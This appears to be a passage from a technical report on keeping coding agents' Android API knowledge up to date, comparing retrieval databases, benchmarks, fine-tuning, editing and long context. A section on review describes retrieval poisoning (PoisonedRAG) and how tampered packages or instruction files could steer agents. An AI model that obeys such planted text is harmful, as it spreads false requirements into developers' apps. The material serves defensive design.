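Updating the database doesn't update copies of its text in other programs. Many systems cache the results of frequent queries and return them without searching again, so they may return an outdated definition until the cache discards it. Including the database's release number in the key under which the cache stores each result prevents this, because new queries then don't match old results.

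Agents' own notes are harder to correct because they mix definitions with other information. A note such as "use `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` for the gallery" has no link to the database entry it came from. If the agent saves the entry's name and the database's release number with the note, a program can find every note that relies on an entry the update has closed.

Installed files can also go out of date. The Next.js team used to offer skills that explained parts of the framework. The team has since retired those skills and tells users to run an update command to remove installed copies. Until a user does so, the agent can still open the old skill.

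Even copies of Google's description of its own documentation service differ on how quickly new pages are added. One copy, last updated in December 2025, gives a target of 24 hours. A copy on Google's Chinese site gives 24 to 48 hours, and the most recent version gives 48. A system that had indexed an older copy would give the wrong delay when asked.

### How many entries are out of date?

Suppose a yearly release changes a share c of the entries and the team updates the database L days later. For those L days, a share c of the database is stale, and for the rest of the year none of it is. The average over the year is

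average stale share = c × L / 365

With c at 10%, different delays give these results:

| Delay | Average over the year | Share on each day before the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.03% | 10% |
| 2 days | 0.05% | 10% |
| 14 days | 0.4% | 10% |
| 180 days | 4.9% | 10% |
| 365 days | 10% | 10% |

If nobody updates the database, the share of stale definitions grows every year. If 10% of the definitions changed at random each year, 27% would be stale after three years (1 − 0.9³).

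Programmers see far more errors than the average share of stale entries suggests, because just after a release they ask mostly about what changed. Suppose a team asks 1,000 questions a year, 400 of them in the 30 days after a release, and half of those 400 concern changed entries. If updating the database takes 30 days, the operator's dashboard would show that only 0.8% of entries were stale on average over the year, but 200 of the 1,000 questions, or 20%, would reach a stale entry.

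The formula also leaves out new functions. Before the update, the 1,500 additions in the example above have no entries, so a search for one returns a similar entry instead.

A team that updates the database once a year will also miss the minor releases. If Android 18 arrives in mid-June 2027, the database will have lacked the changes in Android 17 QPR2 for about 217 days by then. Even if QPR2 affected only 1% of entries, an average of 0.6% of entries would be outdated over the year, more than ten times the average from a two-day delay after a major release.

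### Google's Developer Knowledge API

Google offers its developer documentation as a database that agents can search. *Introducing the Developer Knowledge API and MCP Server* (Kuras, 2026) announced a public preview on 4 February, and the service became generally available on 16 April. The database covers the Android developer site and about 20 others. Agents can connect through the Model Context Protocol to use three tools, which Google describes in *Connect to the Developer Knowledge MCP server*. `search_documents` returns short passages, `get_documents` returns whole pages, and `answer_query` has a Gemini model write an answer from the documentation.

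At launch, Google re-indexed a page within 24 hours of an update and planned to shorten the delay. But the target is now 48 hours, which Google also gives as two business days. By the second measure, a page published on a Friday evening could be re-indexed as late as Tuesday and still meet the target. Even so, the delay barely affects the yearly average.

The bigger limitation for Android is that, according to Google's *Release notes* (2026), programs can filter searches by website, page address and the time of the last update, but not by API level. The update time is a poor substitute for API level because it changes whenever a page's content or metadata does. The MCP server, which most coding agents would use, doesn't offer any of these filters. An agent that needs the definition for API level 32 has to put the level in its query and check the returned text itself.

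The service also excludes GitHub, blogs and videos, so a change Google has announced only on a blog won't be in the results. Kuras wrote that Google planned to add structured entries for individual API functions, but the service's overview still describes the content as unstructured text.

A search can fail for reasons unrelated to the documentation, such as a request limit. Since October, `answer_query` has had a limit of ten requests a minute in addition to 50 a day for each project. Google provides a skill that instructs agents to check whether a search succeeded before they answer. Without this check, an agent might mistake a request-limit error for a lack of documentation and answer from parametric knowledge.

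### The Android Knowledge Base

In April 2026, Android Developers introduced a second source, the Android Knowledge Base. Agents reach it through the `android docs` command or through Android Studio, Google's program for writing Android apps. It combines the documentation for Android, Firebase (Google's online services for apps) and the Kotlin programming language with Google's general developer pages. Google says it is meant to let a model whose training ended a year ago still recommend current methods.

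The announcement describes the database as "frequently updated" but gives no interval, so an operator can't calculate the average stale share without measuring the update delay. It also emphasises the latest guidance and doesn't mention a way to request rules for an older API level. The latest guidance is probably what a programmer wants for a new app, but an agent working on an app that still has to run on Android 12 needs a second source.

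### Documentation inside the package

Next.js avoids the delay by not having a separate database. Since version 16.2, released in March 2026, the installed package has included the complete documentation as text files (Next.js, 2026). An `AGENTS.md` file in the project contains an instruction for the agent to read them before it writes code. The approach developed out of a Vercel test in which an index that was always in the context did better than an optional skill.

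When a project upgrades, its documentation changes with the code. A project that stays on an old version keeps the documentation that matches it. In version 16.3, the development server also writes the instruction in `AGENTS.md` and keeps it up to date whenever it detects a coding agent.

The bundled files cover only the installed version of Next.js. An agent planning an upgrade can't use them to read about the next version until it installs that version, and the project's other libraries need separate documentation. If the Next.js team corrects a mistake in the documentation, projects get the correction only when they install a newer package.

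This arrangement would only partly work for Android. A Next.js website runs on the version its programmers installed, but an Android app runs on whatever Android version each user's phone has. Documentation bundled with SDK 37 would match the version an app targets, but not all the versions it has to support.

| Arrangement | Delay after new documentation | How the agent gets the right version | Main gap |
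|---|---|---|---|
| Developer Knowledge API | Target of 48 hours | Reads it from the text | No filter for API level |
| Android Knowledge Base | Not stated | Reads it from the text | Interval unknown |
| Documentation bundled with Next.js | None for the installed version | Package and documentation match | One version of one library |

A company with its own Android database can take the text from Google's service within days and add the version ranges and filters itself.

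### Speed and review

Reviewing changes before publishing them catches mistakes but delays the update. At one minute per entry, a person would need 107 hours, or about 13 working days, to review the 6,400 entries in the example update. If the review began on the day of the release, the delay would be about 18 calendar days and the average stale share 0.5%, compared with 0.03% for automatic publication within a day.

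Starting the review at Platform Stability removes much of this trade-off. Android 17's schedule left 82 days for the review, and Android 18's should leave about as many or more. On release day, the program compares the final specification with the reviewed one, and people only need to check the differences. Minor releases also have betas. Those for Android 17 QPR2 began on 20 July, almost four months before the release.

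Review matters because anyone who can write to the database can mislead the agent. Zou and colleagues demonstrated this in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). For each question they targeted, they added five false texts to databases of millions of texts. In one version of the attack, each false text contained the question, so its embedding was very close to the query's and the search ranked it highly. The models gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. The size of the database gave no protection, because the search returns only the top few entries.

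An attacker could add a false requirement to an Android database, such as an extra permission that apps for API level 38 need to read contacts. An agent that trusts the database would add the permission to every app it updates.

Google accepts some of this risk in its advice for its own service. Operators can run a security filter that checks retrieved text for malicious instructions, but it sometimes blocks harmless documentation. Google recommends blocking only high-confidence detections, because its server returns public pages from trusted Google sources. It says operators can also consider turning off the filter if the agent has no other tools with access to private data. This is reasonable unless someone tampers with the pages, in which case the filter would be one of the few safeguards left between the altered text and the agent.

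Bundled documentation has a similar weakness. The Next.js development server writes into a project's instruction file and restores its text if someone deletes it, unless the project has turned this off. Agents give instruction files high priority, so anyone who published a tampered version of the package could instruct the agents of everyone who installed it.

A sensible compromise is to publish some changes automatically and hold others for review. A program can check that a new function's name and version match Google's specification, so those entries can be published automatically. A person should review entries from outside sources, and any change that adds a permission or relaxes a rule, before they are published. Each entry should include the address of its source page so that a program can fetch the page again and compare its text with the entry.

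### Checks for operators

The most useful test questions have different answers in different releases, because a database that missed an update will get them wrong. Three Android examples are:

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which permission does an app need to read other apps' photos? | `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` (target level 32) | `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` (target level 33) |
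| Can an app with only `CALL_PHONE` set up call forwarding through `sendUssdRequest()`? | Yes (Android 17 as first released) | No (Android 17 QPR2) |
| Does Android automatically grant another app access to shared content? | Yes, in certain cases (target level 37) | No, the app has to grant it (target level 38) |

The operator should ask each question once for every platform version and check both the retrieved entries and the final answer. If the system retrieved the right entry but gave a wrong answer, updating the database won't help. It also helps to ask every question with retrieval turned off. A model that already knows the answer will pass even if the database is out of date, so that question is a poor test of the database. New models will know more of the answers, so the operator will have to add questions from the latest release.

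Asking more test questions after an update makes small faults easier to detect. If the update missed 5% of the changed entries, 60 questions about randomly chosen changes have a 95% chance of including at least one missed entry (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If it missed only 1%, reaching the same chance takes about 300 questions. A program can check every entry by comparing stored fingerprints with the official pages, which takes less computation than asking hundreds of questions, but only the questions also test the search and the model.

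Running a few of them every day also catches faults unrelated to releases. On 8 October 2026, Google reported that `answer_query` was returning truncated answers, and it fixed the problem the next day. An agent that received half a definition during that time might not have detected that the rest was missing.

A definition that hasn't changed for eight years may still be correct, so the database should record when a program last compared each entry with its source. The operator should get an alert if that was more than, say, three days ago, or if the newest Android version in the database differs from the newest one on Google's release page. The size of each update is worth monitoring too. If a major release appears to change nothing, the program that looks for changes has probably stopped working, and if it appears to change 60% of the entries, Google has probably redesigned its website.

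## Should new knowledge be retrieved, trained in or placed in the prompt whole?

A database needs updating after every release, and a search can still miss the right entry. A team could avoid both problems by adding new facts to the model's weights, putting the whole specification in the context, or letting the agent run its code and learn from the errors, but each method has drawbacks.

### Training a newer model

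Only a model's developer can train its successor, which takes months and a great deal of computing, so everyone else has to wait. If a developer releases a model every R months and the training data ends d months before each release, the newest model is on average d + R/2 months out of date. For Claude Fable 5.1, d was at least two months. If the next model with newer data took six months to arrive, Fable 5.1's knowledge would be at least five months old on average over that period and at least eight months old at the end.

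A model can miss a platform update that comes out soon after its training data ends. The training data of Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026, and the first beta of Android 17 QPR2 came out on 20 July, so the model can't have learned that release's restriction on call forwarding.

Developers also can't delete one outdated entry from a model's weights or filter the weights by API level, as they can with a database, and a model that answers from its weights has no source page to cite.

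### Android Bench

Google launched Android Bench in March 2026 to measure how well models handle Android work. The first version has 100 tasks, each a real problem from a popular open-source Android project, with topics including runtime permissions and breaking changes between SDK versions. The model receives a description of the problem and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Android Developers chose the tasks from 38,989 proposed code changes, and the median solution changes 32 lines. At launch, models solved between 16% and 72% of the tasks, as McCullough (2026) reported in *Elevating AI-assisted Android development and improving LLMs with Android Bench*.

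The best score rose quickly:

| Date (2026) | Version | Best model | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 100 tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.4% |
| 5 May | 100 tasks | GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| 8 July | 100 tasks, new framework | Claude Fable 5 | 84.5% |
| 17 September | 30 long tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 28.0% |
| 11 November | 30 long tasks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40.0% |

Most of these scores come from Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), and the last is from Android Developers' *Android Bench 2.0*. The top score on the 100 tasks reached 91.8% between July and September, and four models scored above 90%, according to Android Developers' *Android Bench* page of 11 August.

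Part of the rise came from a change in the test. In July, Google moved the benchmark to a new framework, which Android Developers Blog (2026) described as causing "a minor shift in scoring". But GPT-5.5 went from 74.0% to 80.2% without any change to the model, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 42.0% to 62.5%. The 17 models on both the June and July lists gained 5.5 points on average. The rise from 84.5% in July to 91.8% in August happened on the new framework, so it is better evidence of progress.

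The scores reflect both engineering skill and knowledge of the platform. Android Developers calls the benchmark a measure of "Android engineering competency". A model can fail because it doesn't know a new rule or because it can't navigate a large project. It can also succeed without knowing the rule if the project's existing code shows how to apply it. The models had a tool for running shell commands, and their instructions included some guidance on Android, so they weren't relying on parametric knowledge alone.

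The tasks also came from changes made over the previous three years, and many of the models probably trained on code from that period. Google put a marker string in the task files to discourage developers from training on them and checked successful runs by hand, but the original fixes are public. A score of 91.8% therefore shows that a recent model can do ordinary Android work from the past few years, but not how it would handle a rule introduced last month. Google didn't compare scores with and without current documentation.

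Version 2.0 is much harder. Android Developers Blog's *Android Bench 2.0* (2026) describes tasks that take an engineer several days or even a week, and most models now work with an agent from their own developer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 40.0% of attempts, with a margin of error from 24% to 56%. The benchmark estimated that its attempts were 80.9% complete on average. One task moves the password manager Bitwarden from version 2 of Android's navigation library to version 3. Each of the five best models failed it in all five attempts, although their attempts were 91% to 95% complete. Large migrations have many places to make a mistake, so these failures may have little to do with outdated knowledge.

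### Which information does a model need?

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, isolated missing knowledge more directly. They chose functions that a model couldn't use without help and then varied the information it received. The team built the benchmark in four steps:

1. They compared current releases of 21 Python libraries with the last releases before December 2023 and listed functions that were new or had different parameters.
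2. GPT-5 mini wrote coding tasks for these functions. Each description says what the code should do but doesn't name the function.
3. For each model in the study, the team kept only the tasks that it failed in three out of three attempts without documentation.
4. They dropped tasks that GPT-5 mini couldn't solve even with full documentation.

For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, this left 1,670 tasks on 856 functions, classes and methods. A program passed if it ran without errors, called the intended function and made the same calls as the reference solution.

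The documentation for each function had four parts: its signature (the name and parameters), up to three usage examples, a description of how it works, and its source code. The first column of results shows how often the model passed when it received the right function's documentation. In the second, it received the top five results of a search:

| Information | Given directly | Found by search |
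|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Description | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Name only | 20.4% | 8.1% |
| Signature | 43.0% | 25.6% |
| Source code | 50.0% | 26.1% |
| Examples | 67.2% | 44.8% |
| Signature and examples | 69.5% | 49.4% |
| All four parts | 71.4% | 51.0% |

The score without documentation is close to zero because the third step removed every task the model could already do, so the useful comparison is between the other rows. Examples alone came within about four points of the full documentation. Descriptions hardly helped, because they explain what a function does but don't show how to write the call. Only 14% of the programs written from a description contained a call to the right function.

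Signatures mattered more when a function had changed:

| Kind of function | Tasks | Signature | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1,376 | 39.6% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Changed | 294 | 58.8% | 61.2% | 71.4% |

Adding the signature to the examples raised scores by less than one point for new functions and by ten points for changed ones. All six models in the study showed this pattern. One changed function, in the image library `diffusers`, gained a parameter called `output_type`. The signature lists the parameter, but an example that doesn't use it looks just like code for the old version.

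The design favoured examples, because GPT-5 mini wrote the tasks from the same examples that the models later received. When the team generated new examples to check this, success with examples alone fell from 67.8% to 61.0% on the tasks they could repeat, still well above the 44.5% for signatures. But for changed functions, the new examples did 8 points worse than signatures, and adding the signature to them gained 15 points. An Android database that serves programmers moving between API levels should therefore store both signatures and examples. The entry format described earlier has fields for the name and the definition, and it would benefit from another for a short, tested example.

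The models still made errors with better information. With all four parts, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B passed 86.0% of the easy tasks but only 44.4% of the hard ones, in which the function was part of a longer program. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models passed 84.2% and 84.8% of their tasks overall. All the models in the study are small by current standards, and a frontier model would probably make fewer mistakes with the same documentation.

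### What the search lost

With all four parts, replacing the right documentation with search results lowered success from 71.4% to 51.0%. The search found at least part of the right function's documentation for 77.4% of tasks. When it didn't, the model passed only 1.9% of the time.

Functions that the search missed explain about 13 of the 20 lost points. The other seven come from tasks in which the search succeeded, where the model passed 65.3% of the time with search results and 74.7% with the documentation given directly. The loss was still 6.4 points when Liu and colleagues restricted the comparison to 960 tasks where several versions of the search had all found the function.

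The experiment can't separate the two likely causes of this second loss. The system split long documentation into 512-word pieces, so the model may have received only part of it. The model also received text about other functions, which may have distracted it, as outdated and irrelevant pages did in the TREK tests.

The search was also weak. It used a small embedding model without keyword search or a reranker, and the model processed only the first 512 tokens of each piece, which cut off the end of 81% of the pieces of the full documentation. A better search would probably recover some of the 13 points. Looking up the exact name wouldn't have helped, because the tasks didn't contain it. An Android agent has the same problem when it needs a function it has never seen, but an agent replacing `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` can start from the old name.

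### Fine-tuning on new material

Two earlier studies shaped the common view that retrieval is better than fine-tuning for adding facts. Ovadia and colleagues compared the two methods in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) and found that retrieval consistently did better. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning and become more likely to invent answers as they learn them.

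Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight. The NovelAPIBench experiments used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With the team's rank of 64, B and A together contain 512,000, or about 3% as many.

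The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 1,502 tasks and tested it on 348 tasks about other functions. Plain fine-tuning used tasks and their solutions. A second method, RAFT, added documentation for the right function and two others to each task, but left out the right function's documentation 20% of the time.

| Model | Without documentation | With full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 71.3% |
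| Plain fine-tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% |

Fine-tuning made the model better at using documentation but didn't replace the documentation. When given documentation, the original model wrote its own code instead of calling the library's function in 6.9% of tasks. After either kind of fine-tuning, this happened in 0.3%. In one task, the original model wrote a loop to take login fields out of a request, while the fine-tuned one called the library function `get_and_pop_keys`.

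Some of this gain may be specific to the test, which fails any program that doesn't call the intended function, even if the program works. But fine-tuning also corrected errors in the surrounding code, fixing 16 of 37 with plain fine-tuning and 24 of 37 with RAFT. Platform rules can also be stricter than a Python library's, since a developer can't write a replacement for an Android permission.

Liu and colleagues had trained the model on functions other than those in the test, so it had no chance to learn the tested ones. They therefore ran another experiment, training the model on two tasks for each function and testing it on a third. Without documentation, the model passed 1.9% of the new tasks with the standard settings. It passed 19.5% with ten passes over the data instead of three and a learning rate five times as high.

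The intensively trained model solved 97.4% of its training tasks, so it had mostly memorised particular solutions. The original model, without this training but with the documentation, passed 65.6% of the same test tasks. When both had documentation, a model trained on the right functions did not do significantly better than one trained on other functions (74.6% against 73.1%).

These experiments used one small model and a few hundred functions. Training on large amounts of new text, as developers do for a new model, might teach the facts more thoroughly. The team didn't test the fine-tuned models with search results, so it is unclear whether RAFT's training with irrelevant documentation would reduce the losses from searching.

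Fine-tuning on last year's Android tasks is therefore a reasonable way to teach a model to read function definitions carefully, a skill that should carry over to next year's functions. The definitions should still come from the database.

### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing tries to change individual facts without a full round of training. Liu and colleagues tested three methods:

- **MEMIT** calculates a change to the weights in a few layers that makes the model produce the new fact.
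- **GRACE** leaves the original weights alone and stores corrections in a separate table. It applies a correction when the model's internal state is close enough to one it stored.
- **AlphaEdit-LoRA** trains a small addition to the weights but restricts it to directions that should have little effect on other knowledge.

None of them passed more than 1.7% of the 348 test tasks without documentation. With documentation, they passed 72.1%, 70.1% and 75.6%, none significantly better than the original model's 71.3%.

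The poor scores without documentation are weak evidence against editing. The team tested the model on different functions from the ones they had edited in, so it never had the facts it needed. The experiment shows that editing doesn't improve a model's general ability to use documentation, which it isn't meant to do. It didn't test how well the model would use a function whose details the team had edited in.

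Model editing works poorly for rules that change between versions. An edit that makes the model answer `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` instead of `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` is right for Android API level 33 but wrong for level 32. The editor would have to add a condition for every level and repeat the edits on each new model.

### Placing the whole specification in the context

Placing the entire specification in the context removes the risk that a search will miss the right entry. The first limit is size. The example database in the previous section had about 50,000 current entries. At 200 tokens each, they total 10 million tokens, almost ten times GPT-6 Astra's context window. A library with 1,000 entries takes up 200,000 tokens and fits easily.

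The second limit is repetition, because an agent sends its context to the model again at every step. Over 50 steps, the 1,000-entry library would add 10 million tokens of input. Ten searches that return five entries each would add 500,000 tokens, a twentieth as much, even if all 50 entries were in the context from the first step. Providers often charge less for text that repeats from one step to the next, which narrows the gap in cost.

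Full documentation also contains many similar definitions, and the model has to pick the right one. In the experiments described earlier, additional text hurt Qwen2.5 7B badly, while GPT-5.4 mini was much less sensitive to how many outdated pages it received. Newer models may therefore work well with a complete manual. Liu and colleagues couldn't test this, because their model could read at most 16,384 tokens. Their largest collection documented 668 functions and would probably fit in a current model's context, so repeating the experiment with all of it in the prompt would test this directly.

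A team can combine these methods. If Android had 300 permissions that ordinary apps can use and each needed 50 tokens for its name, version ranges and replacement, the complete list would take 15,000 tokens. A harness could keep that list in the context and use search for the tens of thousands of functions. The list should cover only the API levels that the app supports, or it would again put old definitions next to new ones.

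### Learning from errors

An agent that can run its code can discover without documentation that a call fails, even when Google hasn't documented the change that broke it. But outdated code often still runs, as with the old storage permission, so the agent gets no error.

The NovelAPIBench results suggest that this is common even for ordinary functions. Without documentation, the original model wrote its own version of the missing function in 272 of the 348 test tasks. Some of those programs probably crashed, but when a replacement works, the agent gets no sign that a library function exists. In another 19% of the tasks, the model failed on an import, the syntax or a parameter, which usually produces an error message that the agent can act on.

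An error message may identify the mistake without giving the solution. In the Qiskit tests described earlier, many repairs failed even though the model had the error message and notes on what had changed. An agent can also read the installed library's source code. In the table above, source code alone gave 50.0%, more than signatures did, so it is a good fallback when the documentation is missing or wrong.

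Testing code by running it is slow on a platform with many versions. An Android app that supports API levels 31 to 37 needs a test device or emulator for each of the seven levels, and the tests have to cover the feature that changed. For example, a test that only opens the app's first screen won't detect that the gallery is empty.

### Choosing a method

Android has tens of thousands of definitions, several releases a year and apps that need old versions, so its definitions belong in a database with version filters. Tests on devices can reveal rules missing from the database, and a newer or fine-tuned model will make better use of the entries it receives. For a small library that changes once a year, putting the manual in the context may be enough.

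| Method | How often facts can change | How many facts | Old versions still in use | Can the answer cite a source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a newer model | Less often than new models appear | Very many | Poor: the model can mix versions | No |
| Fine-tuning on new material | Rarely, since each change needs more training | Hundreds or more, but learned unreliably | Poor, for the same reason | No |
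| Editing single facts | Rarely | A few | Poor: an edit can overwrite a rule that some apps need | No |
| Whole specification in the context | As often as someone updates the file | A few thousand short entries | Good if the file covers only the right versions | Yes |
| Retrieval | Daily, if the database keeps up | Millions | Good with version filters | Yes |
| Running the code | At any time, even without documentation | Only those the tests cover | Good, with a test device for each version | Only the test result |
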